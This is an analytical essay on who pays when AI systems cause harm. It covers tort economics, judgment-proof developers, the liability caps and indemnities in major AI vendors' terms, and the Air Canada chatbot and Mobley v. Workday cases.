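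De Chiara and colleagues also argue that professionals with a lot of reputation to lose may avoid AI when the developer is liable, because they expect not to bother checking it. But this does not follow from their model. At the same price and accuracy, using the AI and checking it is worth at least as much to the architect when somebody else pays the damages. The condition in their proof holds only if checks catch more than 100% of hallucinations. The argument is more plausible for a hospital where managers buy the system and doctors decide whether to check it.

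### What a good bargain requires

Contracts can produce the right amount of safety only if the buyer can see how safe the product is, the companies can pay, and the people at risk have some influence on the bargain.

In Tsoy's model, customers know how much safety data the developer has collected before they negotiate. De Chiara and colleagues find that when accuracy is visible in this way, user liability leads to efficient investment, because a more accurate system sells for more. When accuracy is hidden, the price depends only on what the buyer expects, so the developer earns nothing from improving the system and invests only if it is liable. Assigning liability then means choosing between careful users and careful developers. With the numbers above, user liability is better when the system's information is sound less than about 65% of the time. Above that level, developer liability is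 better because checks matter less.

Hidden behaviour also undermines Tsoy's finding that the division of liability makes no difference. A liable developer wants its customers to take care, so Tsoy has the two sides bargain over both the fee and the customer's safety data. This works only if the developer can verify what the customer does.

A developer can partly overcome the buyer's doubts by accepting liability voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright owners sued them over material its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage adoption and commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement.

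The division of liability matters again when a company cannot pay. In the medicines chatbot example, nobody retrained the chatbot when the liable company was a start-up with $1 million. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Hay and Spier, which found that making users liable can be enough if they have the money to pay damages and can see how safe the product is. When users cannot pay in full, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall may be better.

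Finally, in Coase's example, the herd stayed the same size even without liability because the farmer could pay the cattle-raiser to keep fewer steers. A cyclist cannot make such an offer to a developer they have never heard of, so without liability, the cyclist's injuries cost the companies nothing and do not affect the terms they agree on. Tsoy's model also leaves out harm that the companies do not pay for, because it does not reduce their profits.

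Tort law can fill this gap by making the companies pay for the injury. Ball's shield would protect the developer from the cyclist's claim, so the injury would affect the companies' negotiations only if the pharmacy remained liable.

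## The case that firms escape liability more than they respond to it

Sceptics doubt that tort law will reliably make companies pay for injuries like the cyclist's. They argue that a company can often reduce its expected payments more cheaply than it can reduce the harm.

### A firm with less money than the harm it can cause

In Shavell's model, a firm spends *x* on care, has an accident with probability *p(x)* and pays for the whole harm *L*. Now suppose that the firm has no insurance and that its assets, *A*, are smaller than *L*. An accident bankrupts it, so it loses *A* and pays nothing more. It therefore minimises

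*x + p(x)A*

and stops spending once *−p′(x)A = 1*. *L* has dropped out, so harm beyond *A* has no effect on how much care the firm takes.

For the medicines chatbot, each $40,000 round of training halves the chance of a $20 million accident, starting from 1%. A developer with at least $20 million buys two rounds. A developer with $10 million buys only the first, because the second would cut its expected loss by just $25,000, and a developer with $1 million buys none.

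If the possible harm were $2 billion, eight rounds would be worth buying, because they would cost $320,000 and cut the expected harm from $20 million a year to about $78,000. The developer with $20 million would still stop at two rounds, leaving $5 million a year of expected harm.

*The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) credits Summers (1983) and Shavell (1986) with beginning the formal study of this problem. Shavell found that firms too poor to pay for their accidents always take too little care.

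The economist Randolph Beard argued in 1990, however, that care costs a firm less than it seems if an accident would bankrupt it, because its victims would have taken the money anyway. A firm that pays for care *x* out of its assets *A*, and has an accident with probability *p(x)*, minimises *x + p(x)(A − x)*, so an extra dollar of care costs it *1 − p(x)* dollars. That is 50 cents if an accident is 50% likely, in which case the firm might even take too much care, but 99 cents if an accident is 1% likely. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, follows Shavell in concluding that this discount matters little for rare catastrophes.

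Van ’t Veld and colleagues think a firm financed entirely by shares gets no discount on care. If such a firm might go bankrupt, its shareholders do best to take out any spare cash as dividends before an accident happens, so each dollar spent on care means a dollar less in dividends.

### Becoming judgment-proof on purpose

A firm can reduce its own *A* by paying out dividends. Suppose the chatbot's developer has plenty of money and would normally buy two rounds of training. It could instead spend $40,000 a year on lawyers who keep enough records out of court that victims win only 30% of their cases, or $30,000 a year to run the chatbot through a subsidiary with assets of $1 million.

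| What the developer does | Spending | Expected damages | Total cost to developer | Expected harm to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys two rounds of training | $80,000 | $50,000 | $130,000 | $50,000 |
| Hires the lawyers | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Uses the subsidiary | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |

The subsidiary costs the developer the least, but it leaves victims with four times as much expected harm as training the model does. A developer that hires the lawyers has little reason to train the model too, because a round of training would then save it only $30,000.

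These figures are invented, and a subsidiary may give its parent company less protection than this. Courts sometimes disregard the separation between the two, and victims may be able to sue the parent for its own carelessness in training the model.

Shipping and oil companies have used similar methods. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Van ’t Veld and colleagues recount that some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned a single tanker. Refiners began to avoid owning oil until it reached their plants, and a Texas trader offered to own it in transit for at least 10 cents a barrel.

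Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, near the end of that period, so the act may explain only part of the increase.

In van ’t Veld and colleagues' model, liability gives small firms a cost advantage because they can escape large claims through bankruptcy. Large firms can offset this if they are better at production or at preventing accidents. Training the most advanced AI models is so expensive that small firms are unlikely to take over that work, but a company with few assets can much more easily sell chatbots built on those models.

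### Whether AI companies can pay

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, examined whether leading AI companies could pay a sudden $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could clearly pay. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere, with annual revenues of about $30 million and $100 million, plausibly could not.

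OpenAI was harder to judge because its investors might respond to such a claim by either investing more or rushing to sell. Trout thought Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, was the start-up most likely to survive by raising new funds.

Anthropic has since become much richer. Its valuation reached $965 billion in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, and it published its filing in October. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that, among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves at the end of June. Mowshowitz (2026) puts the money on hand at $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of that.

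Anthropic has also committed to buy computing power, worth roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's estimate. If the company went bankrupt, suppliers whose contracts it had broken would probably compete with victims for its remaining assets.

Anthropic can easily pay for ordinary injuries. The $20 million chatbot award would be about 0.015% of its cash. The company has already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

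A catastrophe could cost far more than Anthropic has. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports Anthropic's warning in the filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one. At $10 million a life, the million deaths in Weil's example would cost $10 trillion, and Anthropic's cash would cover 1.3% of that.

In a bankruptcy, the company's shareholders would lose its future profits as well as its cash, so the right figure for *A* may be closer to $965 billion. That gives them a strong reason to avoid a $100 billion disaster, but a precaution that reduced the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would still save them nothing.

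Even an ordinary injury can lead to an award that a small intermediary cannot pay. The $20 million award is 20 times the assets of the start-up with $1 million. Insurance could pay some of the difference, and Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI accident seen so far. But insurers are adding exclusions for AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to strengthen the market for this cover. If the UK taskforce is right that negligence claims will often fall on intermediaries and deployers, some victims with ordinary injuries will face a defendant that cannot pay, even though the developer could.

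### Competition and the hope of a rescue

Trout once treated insolvency as the main problem, but later concluded that other pressures matter more for the largest developers. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents.

Competition is one of these pressures. Developers can sell safety that customers notice, such as a chatbot making fewer mistakes, but work on preventing a disaster that has never happened is much harder to sell. Trout cites reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing a model. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% said that safety research should have a higher priority. This evidence suggests that developers do too little, but not how much less they would do without liability.

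Competition may also threaten a company's survival more than lawsuits do. Suppose a six-month delay for more testing would lower a start-up's chance of being ruined by an accident by 0.1 percentage points but raise its chance of running out of money by 5 points. A start-up that wants to survive will release its model now.

Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric studied this choice in a 2017 model that Trout discusses. Firms in the model take even less care than their limited assets would suggest when poor profits are the main threat. When liability is the main threat, they may take more care than is best for society, to protect future profits as well as current assets.

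Anthropic says in its IPO filing that it may delay or cancel a release if a model needs more testing, but warns that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The formula *x + p(x)A* includes only the company's costs and leaves out this duty.

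Developers may also hope the government will rescue them. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to let an essential industry fail, and that both US parties increasingly see AI as essential. If a developer expects a rescue that saves its owners in half of all disasters, it will take care as if it had only half its assets. A government that pays the victims but lets the shareholders lose everything does not in this way weaken the developer's incentive to be careful.

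It is hard to know how much developers count on government help. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible seem to have received quite limited government support, although they relied on public emergency services. Anthropic has particular reason to doubt it would get such help, since Nolan reports that the US Department of War has designated it a supply-chain risk.

A disaster could also bring much stricter regulation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for American nuclear power in 1979. This risk gives developers another reason to be careful. But the new rules would burden all of them, so a careless developer would bear only part of the cost.

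### Reporting and direct rules

Some sceptics would rather have the government impose duties on developers before anyone gets hurt. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, favour mandatory reporting. They expect greater liability to give insurers a large role in deciding which safeguards AI companies adopt. Insurers can probably learn enough about self-driving car crashes to do this well, because the crashes are visible and fairly common. But many failures of chatbots and agents stay hidden, and experts disagree about how to prevent them.

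Schwarcz and Wolff fear that insurers will help companies limit their liability instead of their risk, as they think cyber insurers have done. An insurer might bring in lawyers early to keep information about an incident out of later lawsuits. It might also require safeguards that look good in court but do little to prevent accidents.

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they have in place. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that focused more on liability.

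According to Schwarcz and Wolff, SB 53 caps financial penalties at $1 million, even if an incident causes over 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. For a $1 billion disaster, that is 0.1% of the harm. A developer facing no other consequences would have as little incentive to prevent harm as the start-up with $1 million, which bought no training. But the cap applies only to penalties, and victims can still seek damages under tort law.

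Schwarcz and Wolff value the law mainly because it will produce reports on incidents and safeguards that would help insurers and governments learn which measures work. They argue that the US could have required companies to report cyberattacks twenty years earlier if regulators had not assumed that private companies, led by insurers, would collect the data.

The argument for reporting is stronger than the argument for detailed safety rules, because safety rules require more knowledge. To write a good one, a regulator has to know which safeguards work, and Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers. Courts have a similar problem when they decide whether a developer was negligent.

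Strict liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, as Weil wants, but it works only if the developer expects to pay damages. A regulator can order even a company with no assets to stop selling a dangerous product, but the regulator first has to recognise the danger.

Incident reporting could also make liability work better, because victims could use the reports to show what a company knew and which precautions it skipped. But this gives companies a reason to hide incidents. If a developer faces a fine of at most $1 million for hiding an incident that could lead to a $20 million judgment, it may stay silent.

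## What AI contracts say about who pays

A developer can limit what it owes its customers through its standard terms, without using a subsidiary. Many customers accept these terms without negotiating. The limit does not bind the cyclist, but it affects how much the pharmacy and the intermediary can recover from the developer if the cyclist wins.

### Terms for businesses

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement makes only one promise about quality, that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. It does not promise accurate answers and leaves customers to check them. Neither side's liability to the other can exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence, deliberate wrongdoing and a few other obligations. A version dated January 2026 has the same cap and was still in force in October, according to *OpenAI Business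 Terms*, a page by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which took effect in June 2025 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, contain no warranty about how well the service works. The customer must decide whether answers suit its purpose and whether a person should review them, and must warn its own users to check facts. Liability is again capped at 12 months' fees. The cap has no exception for gross negligence, and it covers claims for negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows.

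OpenAI and Anthropic don't apply their liability caps to indemnities. Both promise to defend customers and pay the damages if someone claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property such as copyright, but not if the claim is that an answer injured someone, discriminated against a job applicant or gave wrong advice. According to Honigman's *AI insurance gap*, a law firm article, most AI agreements also cap indemnities at 12 months' fees, so OpenAI and Anthropic may be more generous on copyright than other vendors.

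Customers give uncapped indemnities in return. OpenAI's standard agreement requires the customer to cover third-party claims related to any application it builds on the service. If the cyclist sued OpenAI over a medicines chatbot and won, the company selling the chatbot would on paper owe OpenAI the whole award. Anthropic asks customers to cover claims related to the data they or their users submit, or to uses that break its policies. That is narrower, although a lawyer might argue that a claim about a wrong answer is "related to" the question a user typed.

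The US government gets better terms. In a version of its contract that federal purchasing officials approved in April 2026, OpenAI no longer requires the customer to indemnify it, and the liability cap does not apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. The models are the same, so the difference comes from who the buyer is, and probably from federal purchasing rules. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that contracts simply assign each risk to whoever can manage it best. It also shows that OpenAI will accept more liability for injuries when an important customer requires it.

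Google and Microsoft cover intellectual property claims as well. Google Cloud gives customers one indemnity for the data it used to train its models and another for what the models generate. Microsoft covers the output of its paid commercial Copilot assistants but not the output of free or consumer versions.

Google's terms for government buyers ask customers to indemnify it, where the law lets them, for uses that break its rules. In October 2026 Google extended those rules to bar customers from using AI agents for high-risk activities, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. Such a ban may prevent some accidents, but it also increases the number of claims that customers have to cover.

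### Terms for consumers

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to people using ChatGPT outside Europe, limit what the company will pay to 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the limit at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A person who has paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover up to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and a free user could recover up to $100 from either. Both companies add that some countries and states do not allow such limits.

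OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations to indemnify it, while Anthropic asks everyone. Suppose a driver asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the two drugs, relies on a wrong answer and hits the cyclist, who then sues Anthropic. On paper, the driver has to repay whatever the lawsuit costs the company. The driver cannot retrain Claude and probably could not pay, so the clause does very little for safety, although it may encourage some users to check answers.

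OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including purchases. If the man whose agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos had been using OpenAI's agent under these terms, he would have borne the loss.

| Terms | Most the company pays the customer | Outside claims the company covers | Outside claims the customer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
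| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Its applications, its content and use in breach of the agreement |
| OpenAI, US government (April 2026) | 12 months' fees, but no limit for injury or death from OpenAI's negligence | Intellectual property | None |
| Anthropic, business (June 2025) | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Submitted data and use in breach of policy |
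| OpenAI, consumer (January 2026) | 12 months' fees or $100 | None | None for individuals, all use for businesses |
| Anthropic, consumer (October 2025) | Six months' fees or $100 | None | All use |

### Where the 88% figure comes from

Lawyers and consultants often repeat that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability. Mack took the figure from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, for *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article on Stanford Law School's website. The article compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with contracts for online software in general.

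| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnity for intellectual property claims | 33% | 58% |

Mack does not report how many AI contracts TermScout counted, how it chose them or how large the caps were. An earlier analysis, Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022), used 880 vendors' standard forms and 289 negotiated agreements from TermScout, but those contracts covered software generally and dated from several years earlier. TermScout is also the only source for the figure, and Mack was its chief executive by March 2026, according to the legal news site Above the Law.

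The sample size matters because the gap between 88% and 81% is small. If TermScout had drawn 50 AI contracts at random, the margin of error on the 88% would be about nine percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. The gap in warranties, 17% against 42%, would still be well outside the margin. The data suggest that AI vendors cap their liability about as often as other software companies but promise much less about their products.

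The figure changed as others repeated it. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025), a law firm's blog post, left out the 81% and added that vendors often limit damages to monthly subscription fees. State of AI's *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines* then cited the law firm for the claim that 88% of AI vendors cap liability at one month's fee. Mack's article does not support that claim, and neither do OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* puts the usual cap for online software at 12 months of fees.

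### Why vendors cover copyright and not injury

The developers do not explain in their terms why they cover copyright claims but not injuries, though some likely reasons are fairly clear. The developer alone chose the training data, and customers cannot check it. Microsoft presented its promise as an answer to customers' worries about being sued. A ruling against one customer could also threaten every product built on the same model, so a developer has good reason to run the defence itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve control of the defence.

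Harm from a wrong answer depends much more on what the customer does. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a September 2026 post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the vendors' argument that the customer may have supplied bad data or skipped a review it had agreed to do, and that open-ended liability can be out of proportion to the fees.

These are good reasons for a developer to refuse to cover every injury, but they don't explain why it covers none. In the medicines example, the developer, not the pharmacy, could retrain the model. Loring and Sevener describe a discrimination case in which a US judge allowed a job applicant to sue Workday, whose software screens applicants, on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. An employer that uses such software is in a similar position to the pharmacy, because it can audit its own hiring but may have no right to examine the algorithm.

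Copyright claims can be enormous, so the size of the claims is not a full explanation either. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed both its uncapped indemnities and the $1.5 billion copyright settlement in its October prospectus. Anthropic paid the first $450 million in August 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That lawsuit concerned Anthropic's own copying of books, so the company would have owed the money without any indemnity. The settlement gives some idea of what a dispute over training data can cost, but it is not evidence that customers have collected anything under the indemnities.

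Two-thirds of the AI vendors in TermScout's sample did not cover intellectual property at all. Law Journal Newsletters (2025) attributes this to uncertainty about who owns the training data. The largest developers face that uncertainty too, but they know what they trained on and can afford to defend a claim. A small company that builds on someone else's model has neither advantage.

### Copyright cover that depends on precautions

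Full cover against copyright claims can create moral hazard, so developers attach conditions to it. OpenAI's cover lapses if the customer switches off or ignores OpenAI's filters, citations or safety features, or should have known that the output was infringing. A Google clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* has similar conditions and also excludes output that the customer uses after a rights holder complains.

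Microsoft asks for the most. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* apply to businesses that build their own products on its Azure OpenAI service. Such a business has to:

- instruct the model to avoid infringing copyright
- test its product for copied material and fix any significant, continuing problem
- keep a report of the results and show it to Microsoft if a claim arrives
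- turn on certain filters, depending on whether the product writes text or code

Some customers show text to users before the filter has finished checking it. If the filter later flags that text as copied, Microsoft does not cover it.

Suppose an intermediary has a 1% chance each year of facing a $2 million copyright claim, an expected annual loss of $20,000. Filters and testing that cost $5,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.4% and the expected loss to $8,000.

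With unconditional cover, the intermediary saves nothing by spending the $5,000 on precautions, so it does not take them. With no cover, it takes them because they save it $12,000. With conditional cover, it has the strongest reason to take them, because spending the $5,000 means it no longer bears any of the $20,000. Microsoft still bears the remaining $8,000, which gives it a reason to improve its filters. In this case, moving the cost to another company can also reduce the harm.

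The conditions only work if customers understand and can meet them. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) thinks few customers will. A business that knows it has no cover will still take the precautions in this example, but one that wrongly believes it has cover will skip them and discover the mistake when somebody sues.

OpenAI's exclusions create another problem for intermediaries. Its cover does not apply to output that the customer has modified or used in combination with other companies' products, and an intermediary's business is often to do this. OpenAI also excludes beta services and a tool that creates synthetic voices, so customers carry more of the risk for some of its newer products.

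A developer could in principle cover injuries on similar conditions. It might agree to pay for injuries caused by wrong answers about medicines if the pharmacy keeps the safety settings on and has a pharmacist review risky answers. This would be harder to administer, because checking whether medical advice was right for a particular patient is not as simple as using software to compare a paragraph with known books and articles.

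### A $20 million claim under a $100,000 contract

Suppose the intermediary sells the medicines chatbot directly to the public and pays the developer $100,000 a year for access. The intermediary has $3 million of its own and no insurance. The chatbot's bad answers injure several people, and a court awards them $20 million.

If the victims win only against the intermediary, it can recover at most $100,000 from the developer, or 0.5% of the award. It may recover nothing, because it must first show that the developer broke a promise and because the contract excludes indirect losses. The victims collect at most $3.1 million.

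If the claimants win against the developer instead, they receive the full $20 million. Under OpenAI's standard terms, the developer can then demand all of it from the intermediary but will get only $3 million. Under Anthropic's terms, the developer bears the whole amount unless the claim relates to submitted data or a breach of policy.

The last column below uses the same training as before, which costs $40,000 a year and halves a 1% chance of the accident.

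| Who loses in court | Developer's final cost | Intermediary's final cost | Victims' shortfall | Developer's yearly saving from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | At most $0.1 million | $3 million | At least $16.9 million | At most $500 |
| Developer, OpenAI's standard terms | $17 million | $3 million | $0 | $85,000 |
| Developer, Anthropic's terms, no breach | $20 million | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

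The developer trains the model only if it expects that the victims could sue it successfully. The indemnity makes little difference because the intermediary can't afford to honour it. If the intermediary had $20 million, OpenAI's terms would reduce the developer's cost to zero. The developer would then have no reason to pay for the training unless the intermediary bargained for it. Courts may also refuse to enforce some of these clauses.

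Even with a cap in each contract, a developer could owe a lot if one flaw harms many customers. If 1,000 businesses each pay $100,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, the developer could owe them up to $100 million in total. Halving a 1% yearly chance of that would save it $500,000 a year on average. But the businesses need a broken promise to sue over, and a developer that sells its model "as is" has promised very little. The scarcity of warranties in TermScout's sample may therefore matter more here than the caps.

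### Which terms reward safety

In OpenAI's agreement, the clearest duty to fix a problem concerns intellectual property. If OpenAI reasonably believes that a service is likely to face an infringement claim, it must replace or modify the service, get permission for customers to keep using it, or end the agreement and refund prepaid fees. The agreement contains no similar duty for a model that gives dangerous answers. Such a duty would require the developer of the medicines chatbot to correct or withdraw the model once it learned about the drug interaction error, before more people got hurt.

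Audit rights mostly cover security. OpenAI will send a customer its latest independent audit report once a year on request, but the audits cover security policies and controls, so a pharmacy would learn almost nothing from the report about how often the model gets drug interactions wrong. If an update materially weakens security, a customer may end the standard agreement by giving notice within five business days, though the clause does not require OpenAI to announce the change.

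Without that information, customers have little reason to pay more for a safer model. Loring and Sevener advise businesses to ask for audit rights, measurable performance guarantees and an indemnity for discrimination caused by the tool. Business Law Today (2024) suggests warranties of accuracy and legal compliance. These are lawyers' recommendations and do not show how often vendors agree.

Morgan Lewis reports that sophisticated customers increasingly want contracts to require testing, accuracy standards and human review at set points. The firm proposes that a vendor using AI to write software should be liable for a security hole in the code it delivers, while the customer bears the risk if it changes the code without retesting. The first remedy would be to correct the work. In financial services, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons suggests that a supplier might accept more liability for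 breaking a promise not to use AI in certain high-risk ways. These arrangements give each company a reason to take the precautions it controls.

Some software companies write terms that do much less for safety. *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*, a post by PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of such terms, gives several examples. Docker, which makes tools for software developers, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, even if the harm was foreseeable, and asks customers to indemnify it against outside claims, which mainly moves the cost to them. Splunk, a data analysis company, appears to remain liable for defects in its AI features, but customers must indemnify it if they misuse those features or fail to provide the required human oversight. Splunk's terms give both sides a reason to be careful, provided the customer can actually supervise the agent.

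Limiting a developer's liability can make sense when the customer controls the main precaution and can pay for the harm. The limit is much harder to defend when only the developer can effectively fix the problem, especially if the customer has little money and no right to see the developer's tests.

To learn how common each kind of term is, researchers would need a dated sample of signed contracts, including negotiated ones, with the cap and fee amounts. They would also need to know how often customers claim under the indemnities and how often developers refuse those claims because of a missing filter or report.

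Measuring the effect on safety would require incident data as well. Microsoft's conditions offer one possible test. Most of them took effect on 1 December 2023, and Microsoft gives customers six months to adopt new ones. A study could compare how often products copied protected text before and after a new condition, with products outside the scheme as a comparison group. A similar study of injuries would need counts of harmful answers per million uses from products with different contracts, adjusted for the risk of each use.

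## Models supplied through other companies or released openly

Several companies can separate a developer from the person its model injures. This distance makes the developer harder to sue and lets it leave losses with its customers more easily. But the developer may still have just as much power to prevent the harm, depending mostly on whether it keeps the model on servers it controls or lets people download it.

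### What each company can do through an API

Most intermediaries use a model through an *API* (application programming interface), an online connection that lets their software send questions to the model and receive answers. The developer can change the model or cut off a customer at any time.

| Precaution | Developer selling API access | Intermediary or deployer | Developer after an open release |
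|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Yes, for all customers at once | Limited, mostly through instructions and some extra training | Only in a new version, which users can ignore |
| Monitor use | Yes, unless privacy terms prevent it | Its own product only | No |
| Refuse dangerous requests | Yes | Yes, in its own product | Only through training that users can undo |
| Suspend a user | Yes | Its own users only | No |
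| Test the product where people use it | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Have staff check answers | Rarely | Yes | No |

The developer can see patterns that no single customer can. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer about medicines once in every 100,000 questions. A pharmacy chain that handles 10,000 questions a month would get one such answer about every ten months, and might dismiss it as a fluke. If the developer served 200 such chains, its model would give about 20 such answers a month. The developer will notice them only if it checks, and some business customers negotiate terms that prevent it from keeping a record of their questions. Those terms protect patients' privacy but make the error harder to find.

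In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG reported that a teddy bear running on OpenAI's GPT-4o had talked to its testers about sex and told them where to find knives. OpenAI suspended the toy's maker, FoloToy, only after outsiders had done this testing. A toyshop could have stopped selling the bear, but only OpenAI could cut off its access to the model.

The pharmacy knows its customers, many of whom may be elderly people who take several drugs, and it can test the chatbot on the questions they ask. *When AI Decisions Allegedly Cause Harm, Who Bears the Risk?*, a post by the law firm Holland & Hart, notes that several companies may share technical control while accountability often falls on the one closest to the person affected. Holding that company accountable works well when better supervision would have prevented the harm, but badly when the fault is in the model.

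### Air Canada and its chatbot

In the best-known ruling against a deployer, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada in February 2024 to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, had used a chatbot on the airline's website in November 2022 to ask about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, which Air Canada did not allow. Moffatt claimed $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

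Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but it did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot or check one against the other.

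The ruling against Air Canada does not bind other courts, and the legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, although McCarthy Tétrault suggests that evidence of training and testing might have shown that the mistake was not negligent. It apparently did not rely on any disclaimer on the website. Its argument based on its contract with passengers failed because it did not file a copy of the contract. A better-prepared company might win on similar facts. The tribunal also did not consider whether a company that supplied the chatbot should pay part of the damages.

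Air Canada said it would comply with the ruling. Lawyers still refer to the case, including Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), writing about South Africa in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy.

Putting the loss on Air Canada makes sense because the airline sets its fare rules and can check the chatbot's answers against them. Its financial incentive to do so may still be weak. If a chatbot misled 1,000 passengers who each lost $800, they would lose $800,000 in total. If only ten claimed, the airline would pay $8,000, so a $40,000 testing program would cost it more than it saved.

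### Workday as its customers' agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the supplier denies responsibility. Workday sells software that employers use to process and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the software and was rejected every time. He alleges that one rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday for discrimination. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the employment laws he relied on did not cover it.

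In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed the main part of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* to continue. US discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin (2024) reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated one of their traditional functions to Workday, because its software rejected some applicants and recommended others. Automating the work made no difference. A company that sells spreadsheets would not become an agent if an employer used one to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

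Control was important to this reasoning. An appeals court had earlier refused to hold individual supervisors liable, partly because a liable employer would quickly correct its own staff. Lin saw no similar reason to excuse Workday, since Mobley had not said that customers tightly controlled its tools. At the hearing, the judge asked about a vendor that secretly designed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. If the employer did not know and the vendor were not liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable.

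The decision is narrower than some summaries suggest. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Lin did not find that the software discriminates. Lin also dismissed claims that Workday was an employment agency, discriminated intentionally or helped others discriminate. The reasoning depends on the wording of employment laws, so it would not directly help the cyclist. It also leaves open whether a developer further up the chain would be liable. If Workday had built its tool on another company's model, applicants would have to argue that the employers' delegation extended to that company too.

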